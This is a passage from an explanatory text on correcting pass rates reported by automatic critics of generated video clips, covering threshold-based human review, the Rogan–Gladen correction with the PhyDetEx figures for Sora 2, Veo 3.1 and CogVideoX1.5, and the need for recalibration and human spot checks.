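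Sending uncertain clips to people can lower both error rates. The same critic, with a d' of 2.12, could use two thresholds, accepting clips that score above the upper one and rejecting clips that score below the lower one. If the thresholds are set so that 5% of bad clips are accepted and 5% of good clips are rejected, people review the clips in between, about 27% of the total. If their verdicts are right, both error rates are 5%, instead of 20% and 10% for the critic alone. This works only if the critic's score ranks clips well, because a near miss that the critic accepts with high confidence never reaches a reviewer.

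A developer who reports the share of clips that pass, as a benchmark does, should also correct that share for the critic's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. The share of clips the critic accepts is, as before, r = pb + (1 − p)a. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this, in different notation, for the true share of good clips:

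p = (r − a) / (b − a).

Wang and colleagues used PhyDetEx to judge 50 clips from each of several generators. It accepted 86% of the clips from Sora 2, 72% from Veo 3.1 and 52% from CogVideoX1.5. Correcting for PhyDetEx's error rates on its own test set changes these shares to 95%, 73% and 43%, which widens the gap between Sora 2 and CogVideoX1.5 from 34 points to 52. With only 50 clips, the corrected figure for Sora 2 has a margin of error of about 15 points, even before counting the uncertainty in those error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a method that includes this uncertainty in the confidence interval and suggests how to divide the labelling effort between good and bad examples.

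*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the critic barely distinguishes good clips from bad ones, because b − a is then close to zero. For MiniCPM-V 4.5 on the *PhyDetEx* test, b − a is 0.08, so a one-point change in the acceptance rate would move the corrected share by 12.5 points. The correction also adjusts only the total, so it can't identify which accepted clips are bad.

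A developer with a fixed quality limit can use the same relation in reverse, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does for text models. A critic with b = 0.9 and a = 0.2 rejects 10% of the good clips and 80% of the bad ones, so if at most 10% of the clips may be bad, it should reject at most 17% of all clips. The observed share has to be somewhat below 17% to allow for sampling error.

The developer should repeat the calibration whenever the critic, its prompt or the generator changes. Old labels can be reused for a new generator only if the critic's error rates are the same on both generators, which is unlikely if the new generator's bad clips are mostly near misses. Between calibrations, people should keep checking a random sample of the accepted clips, even if the reject rate falls. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automatic judge of text agents that found only about a fifth of the known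 kinds of failure, and concluded that a reject rate near zero from such a judge is almost no evidence of how many failures there are.
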